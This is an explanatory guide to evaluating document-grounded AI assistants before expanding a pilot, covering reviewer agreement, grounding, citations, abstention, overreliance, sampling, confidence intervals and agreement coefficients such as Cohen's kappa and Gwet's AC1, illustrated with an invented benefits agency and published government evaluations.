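# Reporting reviewer agreement, grounding, citations, abstention and overreliance before expanding an AI system

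## What must be known before an AI system is expanded

A pilot is a small, usually short trial of a new way of working, which an organisation runs before committing to wider use. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025), a guide for officials who design such trials, lists what a pilot is for: understanding how delivery works in practice, finding early evidence of the intended outcomes, testing feasibility, and deciding whether to scale up. Many organisations now pilot assistants that run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. These assistants commonly search a fixed collection of documents for relevant passages, then write an answer from them and cite the sources. When the pilot ends, someone must make an expansion decision: extend the system to more users, tasks or places, keep it at its current scale, or withdraw it.

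In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency has given 40 caseworkers an AI assistant that answers their questions from the agency's rulebook, and managers propose to give it to 2,000. The pilot went reasonably well, but the rollout may not, because expansion changes the conditions under which the pilot produced its results.

### What an expansion changes

If fifty times as many caseworkers use a system at the same rate, they will meet fifty times as many mistakes, provided the error rate stays the same. It may not, because pilot users are rarely typical. Participants in the Australian public service's trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, nominated themselves. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations* lists this as a source of selection bias, and also notes that the mix of jobs and grades differed from the service as a whole. Volunteers may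 be better than their colleagues at spotting errors, or more forgiving of them. Britain's Department for Business and Trade reduced this problem in its three-month Copilot pilot by giving about 30% of 1,000 licences to randomly selected staff and the rest to volunteers.

Pilots can also yield less evidence than their length suggests. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week trial with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, averaging 14 prompts each, or roughly 550 prompts in all. Use fell over time and varied by site, and the heaviest users worked where staff took part in training and colleagues supported one another. The report of falling use is somewhat more credible because it comes from the chatbot's developer. A large rollout may not reproduce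 the support found at those sites. J-PAL, a research network on anti-poverty policy, warns in *Scaling up an evaluated pilot* that context can differ even within one country, and that planners must ask whether the administration can deliver at the larger scale.

Later users may also know less about the subject. In *The Decision to Verify*, a 2026 study of people searching for information with a chatbot, participants who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, while those who were more sceptical or more digitally literate did better. Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with the subject also did worse, so asking people whether they know the subject is a poor safeguard.

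The Australian Treasury distinguishes between extending a programme to more people in similar settings and adapting it to different ones, and asks whether the adaptation will make it less effective. Expanding an AI system can involve both more users and new topics. Caddy, an assistant for advisers at the British charity Citizens Advice, began in six local offices. According to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, the government's AI incubator then planned pilots in several departments, where the questions will differ. A change in the mix of questions can alter the overall fault rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose a system gets 5% of routine questions wrong and 25% of unusual ones. If unusual questions make up a fifth of the work, the overall fault rate is 9%. If they make up half, it is 15%.

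Human supervision also tends to decrease as a system expands. In the Caddy design that Stanford Law School describes, a supervisor reviews, edits and approves each response before the adviser can use it. UKAuthority reports that early trials found 80% of responses good enough to pass on unrevised, which leaves one in five for the supervisor to fix or reject. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates reliability after deployment as a weighted average of outcomes with and without human review. If reviewed answers are right 98% of the time and unreviewed ones 90%, reliability is 98% when every answer is reviewed and 90.8% when one in ten is. The paper has to assume a success rate for human review because its test set does not include that review, but an organisation with a pilot can measure it. The organisation should also measure the error rate of its deployment rule on the answers that the rule would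 release, as *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out.

### What average accuracy leaves out

A headline accuracy figure, the share of answers that are right, describes the system without the people who use it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), the closest real parallel to the invented agency, shows how much that omits. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations 45 multiple-choice questions each on the rules for food assistance. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, which the researchers had fixed in advance as right or wrong to vary its accuracy from 53% to 100%.

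Caseworkers scored 49% on their own and 76% with a chatbot that was 96–100% accurate. The higher score was still about twenty points below what they would have scored by copying every suggestion. On easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, although that comparison included only four easy questions. The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the accuracy they perceived and the true accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

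The question format also affects accuracy. Gosciak and colleagues tested the real chatbot from the Los Angeles pilot on 89 questions, and it scored 85% when they were multiple choice and 76% when it had to answer in free text. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test may therefore overstate how well a system will answer questions that caseworkers ask in their own words.

People using an AI system can perform far worse than the system does alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Testing the models alone would not have revealed this problem. The participants were members of the public using models that are now old, so the figures will not carry over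 to trained caseworkers.

Workplace trials often measure other things. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covered 3,549 staff and set out to assess task efficiency, job satisfaction and the quality of work. Those are reasonable aims, but a caseworker can work faster and be more satisfied even when the system's answer is wrong. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability, are poorly suited to answering questions about adoption, safeguards and oversight. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes that organisations write down the outcomes and subgroups they will examine before deployment, and that they stop evaluating for an "average user". This is sound advice, because outcomes chosen after the results are known usually make the system look good.

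### Five questions for a pilot

Before expanding an assistant that answers from documents, an organisation needs evidence on five questions.

1. **Do reviewers agree on what a good answer is?** A reviewer scores the system's outputs for the evaluation, whereas a user works with them. If competent reviewers differ, the fault rate depends on who did the scoring.
2. **Are the answers supported by the sources?** This is grounding. Reviewers split an answer into claims, meaning single checkable statements, and look for each in the source material.
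3. **Do the citations lead to that support?** A true statement with the wrong reference leaves the user unable to check it.
4. **Does the system decline when it should?** Declining, or saying that it cannot tell, is abstention. A system can abstain too rarely and guess, or too often and be useless.
5. **Do users catch its mistakes?** Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is something people do, as distinct from the trust they feel, so a satisfaction survey cannot measure it.

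Some designers already build separate features for citation and abstention. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes AVA, a World Bank assistant that attaches page-level citations to its statements and has a separate mechanism for replying "I don't know" with a reason. Over 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in its field trial. Interviewees used the citations to verify statements and the refusals to learn what the library did not cover.

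No single check can replace the others, as an invented example shows. A caseworker asks whether a client with savings of 4,000 can get a heating allowance. The assistant replies, "Yes. Clients with savings below 6,000 qualify (rule 12.3)." Whether that answer passes every check depends on the rulebook and on the people reading it.

| The answer passes on | but fails on | because |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreement | Grounding | Both reviewers remember a limit of 6,000 and approve the answer, but the current rulebook says 5,000. |
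| Grounding | Citation | The rulebook does set the limit at 6,000, but in rule 12.5; rule 12.3 concerns appeals. |
| Citation | Abstention | Rule 12.3 supports the limit, but eligibility also depends on the client's tenancy, which the caseworker did not mention. The assistant should have said that it could not tell. |
| Abstention | Users catching mistakes | The rulebook covers the question, so the assistant was right to attempt it. The true limit is 3,000, and the caseworker tells the client that she qualifies. |
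| Users catching mistakes | Reviewer agreement | The limit is 5,000 and the caseworker corrects the figure. Reviewers split over an answer with the right verdict and the wrong number. |

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) scored several systems on whether they chose the right action and also with DeepEval, an automated tool for rating generated text. Among the baseline systems, the one that made the worst decisions got the highest DeepEval score, so an organisation that looked only at that score would have picked it over the other baselines. This evidence comes from a single preprint that tested a handful of systems.

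### Confusion matrix, precision, recall and F1

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from comparing two sets of verdicts, such as an automatic checker's and the reviewers' final ones. A confusion matrix counts where the two sets agree and disagree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers have reached final verdicts on 100 answers and found 10 faulty, while the checker flags 12 of the 100 as faulty.

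| | Truly faulty | Truly sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 8 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) | 12 |
| Checker passes it | 2 (false negatives) | 86 (true negatives) | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

"Positive" here means "flagged as faulty", which is the opposite of good news. Three figures summarise the table:

- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct: 8 / (8 + 4) = 67%.
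- **Recall** is the share of real faults that the checker finds: 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 73%. It falls sharply if either one is low.

The checker's accuracy is (8 + 86) / 100 = 94%, but a checker that never flags anything would have 90% accuracy and zero recall. Whenever faults are rare, a checker can miss all of them and still have high accuracy, which is the main reason to report precision and recall.

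F1 ignores true negatives, so it changes with the choice of positive category. If "sound" is the positive category, the same checker on the same answers has an F1 of 97%. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, though a missed fault can lose a family its benefit and a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes. Anyone who reports F1 should state the positive category and print the four counts beside the score.

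### The invented pilot in numbers

The agency's evaluators draw 500 questions at random from the pilot. This scale is realistic, since *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) describes a team scoring 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand. The assistant answered 400 questions and declined 100. After the reviewers settled their disagreements, they judged 364 of the answers acceptable and 36 faulty, a fault rate of 9%.

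A manager could accurately report these totals as 91% (acceptable answers out of answers given) or 73% (acceptable answers out of questions asked). Readers could not tell from either figure how many of the 100 refusals were sensible, or how many of the 36 faulty answers caseworkers used.

The 9% is also an estimate, since another 400 answers from the same pilot would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For 36 faults in 400 answers, the widely used Wilson method gives about 6.6% to 12.2%. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department, gives the example of a system that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its interval is 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better.

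The interval accounts only for sampling error. It does not allow for reviewers who share a mistaken view of a rule, or for differences between the 40 pilot users and the 2,000 caseworkers who would follow them. Even without those problems, the interval is wide for a decision of this size, since between 660 and 1,220 of every 10,000 answers could be faulty.

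## Choosing the sample and setting up the review

Reviewing more answers would narrow the interval around the agency's 9% fault rate, but it would not correct a poorly drawn sample or a poorly designed review.

### Drawing real questions

The sample should come from the pilot's log, because the agency wants to know how often the assistant fails on the questions caseworkers really ask. Specially written test questions tend to differ from those. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation workflow, built at Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, that generates test questions from a description of an application and its users. The first version split the questions evenly between typical and unusual ones, and between those the application's documents covered and those they did not. Staff who tried it on four workplace assistants found that it produced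 too many questions unlike those they expected in normal use, so the team changed the mix. Generated questions are still useful before a pilot, when no log exists.

A simple random draw gives every logged question the same chance of selection. The draw should cover the whole pilot, since people ask different things in their first week and their tenth. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) includes a simple check for this kind of drift. Consult is a British government tool that assigns themes to the public's written responses to consultations. The Department for Work and Pensions had to start testing the tool before its consultation closed. After the closing date, reviewers checked 200 more responses to each of the 17 questions. Consult's F1 score was 0.85, close to the earlier 0.82. The agency could likewise draw a small extra batch from the last fortnight of its pilot.

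Evaluators should leave out any question the developers used to tune the assistant, because the assistant will do unusually well on those. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) acknowledges this risk for a similar theme-assigning tool, whose developers tested successive versions on the same datasets.

### How many answers to review

The interval of 6.6% to 12.2% around the agency's 9% comes from the Wilson formula. With *p* as the observed fault rate, *n* as the number of answers and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends are:

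(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 36 faults in 400 answers, the numerator is 0.0948 ± 0.0285 and the denominator is 1.0096. The table shows the results of the same formula for smaller and larger samples with the same fault rate.

| Answers reviewed | Faults found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 4.8% to 16.2% |
| 400 | 36 | 6.6% to 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 144 | 7.7% to 10.5% |

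Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as much reviewing, so the agency should first decide what fault rate would change its decision. Reviewing 400 answers is enough if it would refuse to expand at a fault rate above 15%, but if its limit is 10%, even 1,600 are too few to tell whether the rate exceeds it.

Severe faults need a separate calculation. Suppose the agency calls a fault severe if it would wrongly end a client's benefit, and none of the 36 faults found is severe. If the true rate of severe faults is *r*, the chance that 400 random answers contain none is (1 − *r*)⁴⁰⁰. That chance is still about 5% when *r* is 0.75%, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.75%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n* after zero events in *n* trials.

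A sample of 400 answers with no severe faults is therefore compatible with up to 750 severe faults in every 100,000 answers. If 2,000 caseworkers each received one answer a week, they would receive 100,000 in about a year. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, reviewers would need to check 3,000 answers and find no severe faults. Small reviews provide almost no evidence about the rate of severe faults. Testers in the KALEIDOSCOPE pilot reviewed about 40 outputs by hand, and finding no severe faults in 40 would still be compatible with a rate of up to 7.5%.

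### Over-sampling the questions that matter most

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose 4% of the assistant's answers are about appeals, and a mistake in one can make a client lose the right to challenge a decision. A random sample of 400 answers would include about 16 of these. If 5 were faulty, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate on appeals would run from 14% to 56%, which is too wide to be very useful.

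The agency could instead draw 100 appeals answers and 300 others. The invented results below show what happens next.

| | Appeals | All other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pilot's answers | 4% | 96% |
| Answers reviewed | 100 | 300 |
| Faults found | 33 | 24 |
| Fault rate | 33% | 8% |
| Weight per answer | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Adding up the faults gives 57 in 400, or 14%, which overstates the pilot's fault rate because appeals fill a quarter of the sample. To correct this, each answer gets a weight equal to its group's share of the pilot divided by the group's share of the sample, so an appeals answer counts for 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16. The weighted faults are 33 × 0.16 + 24 × 1.28 = 36, and the overall rate is 9% again. The interval for appeals narrows to between 25% and 43%, but the overall rate is slightly less precise, with a margin of about 3.0 percentage points either way instead of 2.8.

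The same group rates can also help predict the fault rate after expansion. If appeals make up 10% of the 2,000 caseworkers' questions, the expected fault rate is 0.10 × 33% + 0.90 × 8% = 10.5%, provided the rate within each group stays the same for the new users' questions.

Over-sampling can also tighten the limit that the rule of three gives for the rate of severe faults. If reviewers found no severe faults in 400 appeals answers, the limit for appeals would be 0.75%. If severe faults could arise only in appeals answers, the overall limit would be 4% of that, or 30 per 100,000 answers. A severe fault on any other topic would disprove that assumption.

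The weights work only if evaluators define the groups by the question and sample at random within each group. Evaluators should keep a separate file of answers that users complained about. These are worth reading, but weighting can't make them representative because nobody knows how likely each answer was to enter the file.

### Writing and trying out the rubric

A rubric is a written guide to the verdicts reviewers can give and what each one means. It has to settle cases on which sensible people differ, such as an answer that reaches the right conclusion but gives the wrong savings limit. It should also specify whether reviewers judge the whole answer or each claim in it. Tan and colleagues set this in the rubric, where claim-level criteria get a label for every extracted claim and response-level criteria get a single label.

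Reviewers also need a way to say that the rubric does not cover a case. In the evaluation for the Department for Work and Pensions, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the same tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, where reviewers added "Other" to 14%. Some had found a gap in the list of themes, but others had forgotten that a suitable theme was already there. Heavy use of such an option can therefore also mean that the list is too long to remember.

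The Department for Transport's coding of one consultation question is a good model for a trial. Its researchers drafted categories from 50 responses, then coded the next 50 independently and discussed any new categories. On 50 separately coded responses, their Cohen's kappa was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. They judged this good enough for one researcher to code the rest alone.

Counting disagreements by category during a trial is useful because it can show which definitions need rewriting. On one question in the Scottish consultation, one theme made up more than half of the themes reviewers removed, and another made up nearly a third of those they added. Rewriting the definitions of those two themes is much less work than retraining every reviewer.

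The trial should be large enough for the common kinds of fault to turn up. The Department for Transport modelled the equivalent problem for themes, and recommends reading 120 of 5,000 responses to be 95% confident of seeing all 15 themes at least once, if each appears in at least 5% of responses. A rough calculation gives a similar figure of 112 responses. A 5% theme has about a 0.3% chance of being missing from a sample that size, so the chance of missing at least one of the 15 is about 5%. The department notes that the sample size depends heavily on the assumed minimum frequency. For 15 kinds of fault that each occur in only 1% of answers, the same calculation gives nearly 570 answers. The department treats its figure as a starting point and tells reviewers to continue reading if new themes keep appearing.

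Answers from the trial should stay out of the final sample, because reviewers wrote the rubric to fit them.

### Reviewers and their disagreements

The agency's reviewers should know the rulebook and have time to look things up. They should not score answers that they relied on during the pilot. A panel made up only of the pilot's keenest users or only of its critics would be a poor choice, because reviewers' opinions of AI can affect their corrections. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked tables of emissions data that an AI system had filled in, a task with objectively right answers. Those who viewed AI favourably left more errors uncorrected, while those who viewed it unfavourably made more corrections, including more unnecessary ones.

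With one reviewer per answer, evaluators can calculate a fault rate but cannot tell how much it depends on the reviewer. Makinson and colleagues reported that Consult scored an F1 of 0.76 against single reviewers, but they could not tell from that evaluation how closely a second reviewer would have matched the first. They planned to use two in future. Reviewing every answer twice is expensive, so the second reviewer can check a random share drawn from every group in the sample. If evaluators send only the difficult answers to a second reviewer, agreement will look worse than it is.

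The reviewers then settle their disagreements to produce the reference label, the verdict that the evaluation treats as correct. Two reviewers can discuss the answer and consult the rulebook, a senior colleague can decide, or three reviewers can vote. With any of these methods, the agency should keep the original verdicts, since they are the only record of how much the reviewers agreed before settling their differences.

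The choice of reference label can change a score substantially. On one of the Department for Transport's questions, the tool's kappa was 0.53 against three reviewers individually and 0.83 against their majority verdict. The majority verdict excludes mistakes made by only one reviewer, so almost anyone competent agrees with it more than with an individual. Across that question and four others in the same dataset, individual reviewers averaged 0.67 against the majority and the tool averaged 0.69. This is a respectable result because each reviewer had helped to form the majority and the tool had not. Comparing the tool's majority score with the reviewers' agreement with one another would have overstated its relative performance.

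Adjudication can also bias a result if it covers only some of the answers. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) compared human and model labels for attributes of a text's author or speaker, and had an expert adjudicate examples chosen mainly for disagreement. This uses the expert's time efficiently, but it can bias the score of an automatic checker if evaluators use the resulting labels as the reference. Suppose each answer is either sound or faulty, and the adjudicator sees only the answers on which the reviewer and the checker differ. Whenever the adjudicator overturns the reviewer's verdict, the reference label changes to match the checker's, while mistakes that both made go unnoticed. Mixing in a random sample of answers on which they agreed, without telling the adjudicator which is which, reduces the problem.

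### Blind and non-blind review

In a blind review, the reviewer gives a verdict before seeing the system's verdict or another reviewer's. Non-blind reviewers often start from a draft and change whatever looks wrong. This is convenient, but people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which is called anchoring.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's score can be inflated when reviewers see its suggestions. They hired 410 online crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations with themes from a fixed list. Some worked unaided and others saw suggestions from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Each reference label was the majority verdict of five people. For the same 200 excerpts and the same GPT-4 labels, GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 when the reference labels came from people working unaided and 0.79 when they came from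 people who had seen its suggestions.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out this effect, because the same suggestions steer them all toward the same labels. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the share of those labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%. People who saw the suggestions also took longer per excerpt, perhaps partly because they had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

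Theme labels are a matter of judgement, so they leave more room for influence than a benefits rule does. Suggestions can influence specialists too, though perhaps less than crowdworkers. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they could see its suggestions.

The Department for Transport used both designs to evaluate its Consultation Analysis Tool. In the blind evaluation, people and the tool separately assigned themes to the same responses. In the live pilots, social researchers looked at the tool's assignments and changed any they disagreed with.

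| | Blind | Reviewers edited the tool's output |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Raw agreement | 93% | 98% |

The evaluators calculated precision, recall and F1 for each response and then averaged them, so the blind F1 is lower than the usual formula would give from the average precision and recall above it. Raw agreement is the least informative row because most themes are absent from most responses.

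The biggest change is in precision. In the blind evaluation, an average of 29% of the themes the tool assigned to a response were missing from the human reference. Reviewers who saw the tool's assignments rejected only about 4% of them. Some may have accepted doubtful themes because the tool had suggested them, but others may have recognised themes that a person working alone would have missed. *WhoSaidIt* found several cases in which a model identified something that annotators had overlooked.

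Anchoring cannot explain the whole gap between 0.75 and 0.93, because the two evaluations used different questions and differed in other ways. Crowdworkers helped produce the reference labels for 8 of the 11 blind questions. People wrote the themes for the blind evaluation, but in the live pilots the tool generated the themes and officials revised them. The department had also upgraded the underlying model before the driving-test consultation, which supplied six of the seven live questions.

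An annex on agreement between people gives a closer comparison. On a blind question about transport strategy, two researchers had a kappa of 0.77 with each other, and the tool scored 0.60 against a person. On a live question put to residents of Kharkiv, where reviewers edited the tool's output, two people had a kappa of 0.75 and the tool scored 0.92. Agreement between people was therefore similar on the two questions, but the tool scored higher where reviewers edited its output. This comparison covers only 50 responses to each of two quite different questions, so it is suggestive at best. On the eight blind questions labelled by crowdworkers, the tool's agreement with individual reviewers was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than their agreement with one another.

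Hiding one reviewer's work from the other also matters when both are people. For two other transport-strategy questions, one researcher coded all the responses and a colleague then reviewed 10% of them. Agreement was 0.99, far higher than the 0.77 researchers reached when they coded separately. The questions differed, but a near-perfect score would be expected when the second reviewer can see the first one's work.

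The department had sensible reasons for using both designs. Blind evaluation tested whether the tool could reproduce human analysis without either side influencing the other, and it let the developers test changes before using the tool on live consultations. The live design showed how the tool performed in its intended use, with corrections from people who knew the policy. The department acknowledges that anchoring may have affected the live results. It also warns that experts can legitimately disagree about themes, so a perfect score is often unachievable. An organisation that reports both figures should say which design produced each, because only the blind design estimates how well the system performs without help.

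### Why editing a shared draft favours the tool

The Incubator for AI evaluated Consult to help the Department for Work and Pensions decide whether to use it on all the responses to a consultation about disability benefits. The 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses. In the first phase, two people independently reviewed each of 17,000 responses and chose identical themes for 65% of them. The F1 between the two reviewers was 0.710. In the second, one person reviewed each of the remaining 70,738 responses and left Consult's themes unchanged for 73%. The F1 between reviewer and Consult was 0.816. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult's mapping was at least as good as a human process.

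That conclusion is too strong, because in both phases the reviewers started from Consult's themes. Suppose two reviewers independently edit the same draft, each leaving 80% of items unchanged, and they never make the same edit. Each reviewer then matches the tool on 80% of items, but they match each other only where both left the draft alone, which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The tool therefore seems to agree with the reviewers more than they agree with each other. This would happen even if every edit corrected a mistake by the tool.

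Real reviewers edit less independently than this calculation assumes. If two people each left 73% of Consult's output unchanged, it would predict that they matched on 53% of responses. The observed figure was 65%, which suggests that they often left the same responses alone or made the same changes. Even so, the shared draft gives the tool an advantage that two people working separately would not have.

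The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. Scores for a related campaign, which sent in its own set of responses, nearly doubled between phases. When two people reviewed each campaign response, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against them, slightly below the reviewers' 0.48 with each other. In the later phase, with one reviewer per response, it scored 0.86. Because scores can change this much between phases, it is hard to compare 0.816 from one phase with 0.710 from another.

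In the second phase the reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so they were not simply approving everything. Their median time was 19 seconds per response, and they spent longer on long responses and on those they changed more. Many responses were only a few dozen words long, so 19 seconds may have been enough to read one and glance at the themes. It would not be enough to check a benefits answer against a rulebook, so a similar median in the agency's review would be a warning sign.

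Because assigning themes is subjective, the Incubator for AI used the double review to estimate how much two people would differ, and treated that as the standard for the tool. The editing screen matched how Consult keeps people involved, so the evaluation gives a fair idea of how much reviewers correct in normal use. Comparing the tool with human analysts would require two people to assign themes to the same responses from the same list without seeing Consult's choices. The evaluators would then compare all three sets.

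A tool also looks better when agreement with either of two reviewers, or groups of reviewers, counts as a match. Consult also analysed responses to the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry in England and Wales. The government's press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, gives F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, compared with 0.74 between the groups. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* instead reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The tool's rate would be expected to be higher because it had two chances to match, while each group had one. In the example with 80% of items unchanged, the tool would match at least one reviewer on 96% of items.

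### Keeping the first verdict independent

The agency's reviewers should judge each answer without seeing other verdicts on it, so the screen should hide flags from automatic checkers, ratings from the caseworker and scores from other reviewers. A fluent answer with a citation may still lead a reviewer to look only for evidence that supports it. To reduce this risk, reviewers could look up some of the sampled questions in the rulebook and note the main points of a correct answer before they open the assistant's.

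By contrast, Tan and colleagues show reviewers highlighted claims and the labels assigned by a judge model (a language model that scores the application's answers). This is meant to make reviewing less tiring and more reliable. Reviewers must choose a label themselves instead of clicking "approve", which may reduce anchoring, but the small pilot did not test this. Anchoring would do the most harm in the next step, which uses the human labels to decide whether judge models are reliable enough to score answers automatically.

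In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators recorded their own judgement before seeing the model's, an order that keeps most of the benefit. The agency could do the same with its automatic checker, then let reviewers reconsider and store both verdicts. It should calculate agreement and the checker's scores from the first verdicts. Comparing the first and second verdicts will show how many faults the reviewers missed on their own.

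Flagging a fault should also take little effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right value for any entry they marked as wrong. The agency's reviewers should be able to mark an answer as faulty with one click, and someone else can write the correction later.

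## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers at the invented agency each gave a blind verdict on all 400 answers. The table counts the verdicts they gave before settling any disagreements.

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 352 | 16 | 368 |
| First reviewer rejects | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Total | 368 | 32 | 400 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the reviewers give the same verdict, here (352 + 16) / 400 = 92%. Either reviewer alone would have reported a fault rate of 8%, but half of each reviewer's rejections were answers that the other had accepted. If the verdicts they shared stood, one of them missed 20 of the 36 faults in the final count. The fault rate would have been 4% if the agency had counted only the answers both rejected, and 12% if it had counted every answer that either rejected.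 The final fault rate of 9% therefore depends heavily on how the reviewers settled the 32 answers on which they disagreed.

### Agreement on each verdict

Evaluators can calculate agreement separately for each verdict. They double the number of answers that both reviewers gave that verdict, then divide by the total number of times the two reviewers gave it.

- **Acceptable:** 2 × 352 / (368 + 368) = 0.96
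- **Faulty:** 2 × 16 / (32 + 32) = 0.50

When one reviewer rejects an answer, the other rejects it only half the time. The calculation is the same as for F1, with one reviewer in place of the automatic checker and "faulty" as the positive category. These two figures are the easiest to explain to a manager, and they show a weakness that can't be seen from the 92% alone.

### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers who rejected answers at random would still agree on many of them. An agreement coefficient usually subtracts this chance agreement. The most common one for two reviewers is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

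κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each verdict. Both of the agency's reviewers accept 92% of answers and reject 8%, so *P*ₑ is 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.853. *P*ₒ is also 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

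### Why rare faults lower kappa

Suppose instead that the assistant were far worse, and the reviewers both accepted 184 answers, both rejected 184, and each accepted 16 that the other rejected. Percent agreement would still be 92%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.84. For the same percent agreement, kappa falls as one verdict becomes more common. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this prevalence effect, often called the kappa paradox, in 1990.

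Equally skilled reviewers can have a lower kappa when faulty answers are rare, and the lower figure reflects a real problem for anyone who relies on their rejections. Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 4% of sound answers and 4% of faulty ones, independently of each other. Their kappa is 0.85 if half the answers are faulty, but 0.46 if only 4% are. In the second case, half of each reviewer's rejections are mistakes, because there are so many more sound answers to misjudge.

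Kappa depends on both the reviewers and the sample, so a difference in kappa between two pilots with different fault rates does not necessarily mean that one team reviewed better. Over-sampling a topic with many faults, such as appeals, can also raise kappa even if the reviewing has not improved.

### When kappa is negative

In *From Judgments to Issues*, for example, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments. Two experts with doctorates in tax law independently scored the results from 1 to 5. On the form of the model's summaries, which covered readability and legal terminology, the experts gave identical scores to 22 of 28 items (78.6%) and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11.

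The average scores imply that one expert gave four summaries a 4 instead of a 5 and the other gave two summaries a 4. Kappa is negative because no summary got a 4 from both. This is weak evidence against the experts, because if they had picked four and two summaries at random, they would have had no overlap about 73% of the time. The scores suggest that both experts thought the summaries were well written, but can't show whether the experts would recognise a badly written one.

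Piccioli and colleagues prefer statistician Kilem Gwet's AC2 coefficient, which was 0.98 for the same scores. They used quadratic weights, which count a one-point difference on a five-point scale as only a sixteenth of the largest possible disagreement. Across their nine scored dimensions, exact agreement ranged from 64% to 100%, but AC2 ranged only from 0.93 to 1.00. Because AC2 stayed so high, it is of little use for identifying which dimensions need a clearer rubric.

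### Does AC1 repair the problem or hide it?

AC1 is Gwet's coefficient for unordered categories, and AC2 is its weighted version. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. If π*ₖ* is the average share of verdicts in category *k*, and there are *K* categories, then

*P*ₑ = Σ π*ₖ*(1 − π*ₖ*) / (*K* − 1)

For the agency, this chance term is 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.147, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.147) / (1 − 0.147) = 0.91. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that the term cannot exceed 0.5. With two categories, it shrinks as one verdict becomes more common, whereas kappa's chance term grows.

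Gwet objects to kappa because its chance term treats every verdict as if the reviewer had given it at random. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) presents this objection along with a reply by Kraemer and colleagues, who note that high reliability is hard to achieve by any measure when the subjects are very alike. On that view, a low kappa correctly shows that the sample varies too little to test the reviewers.

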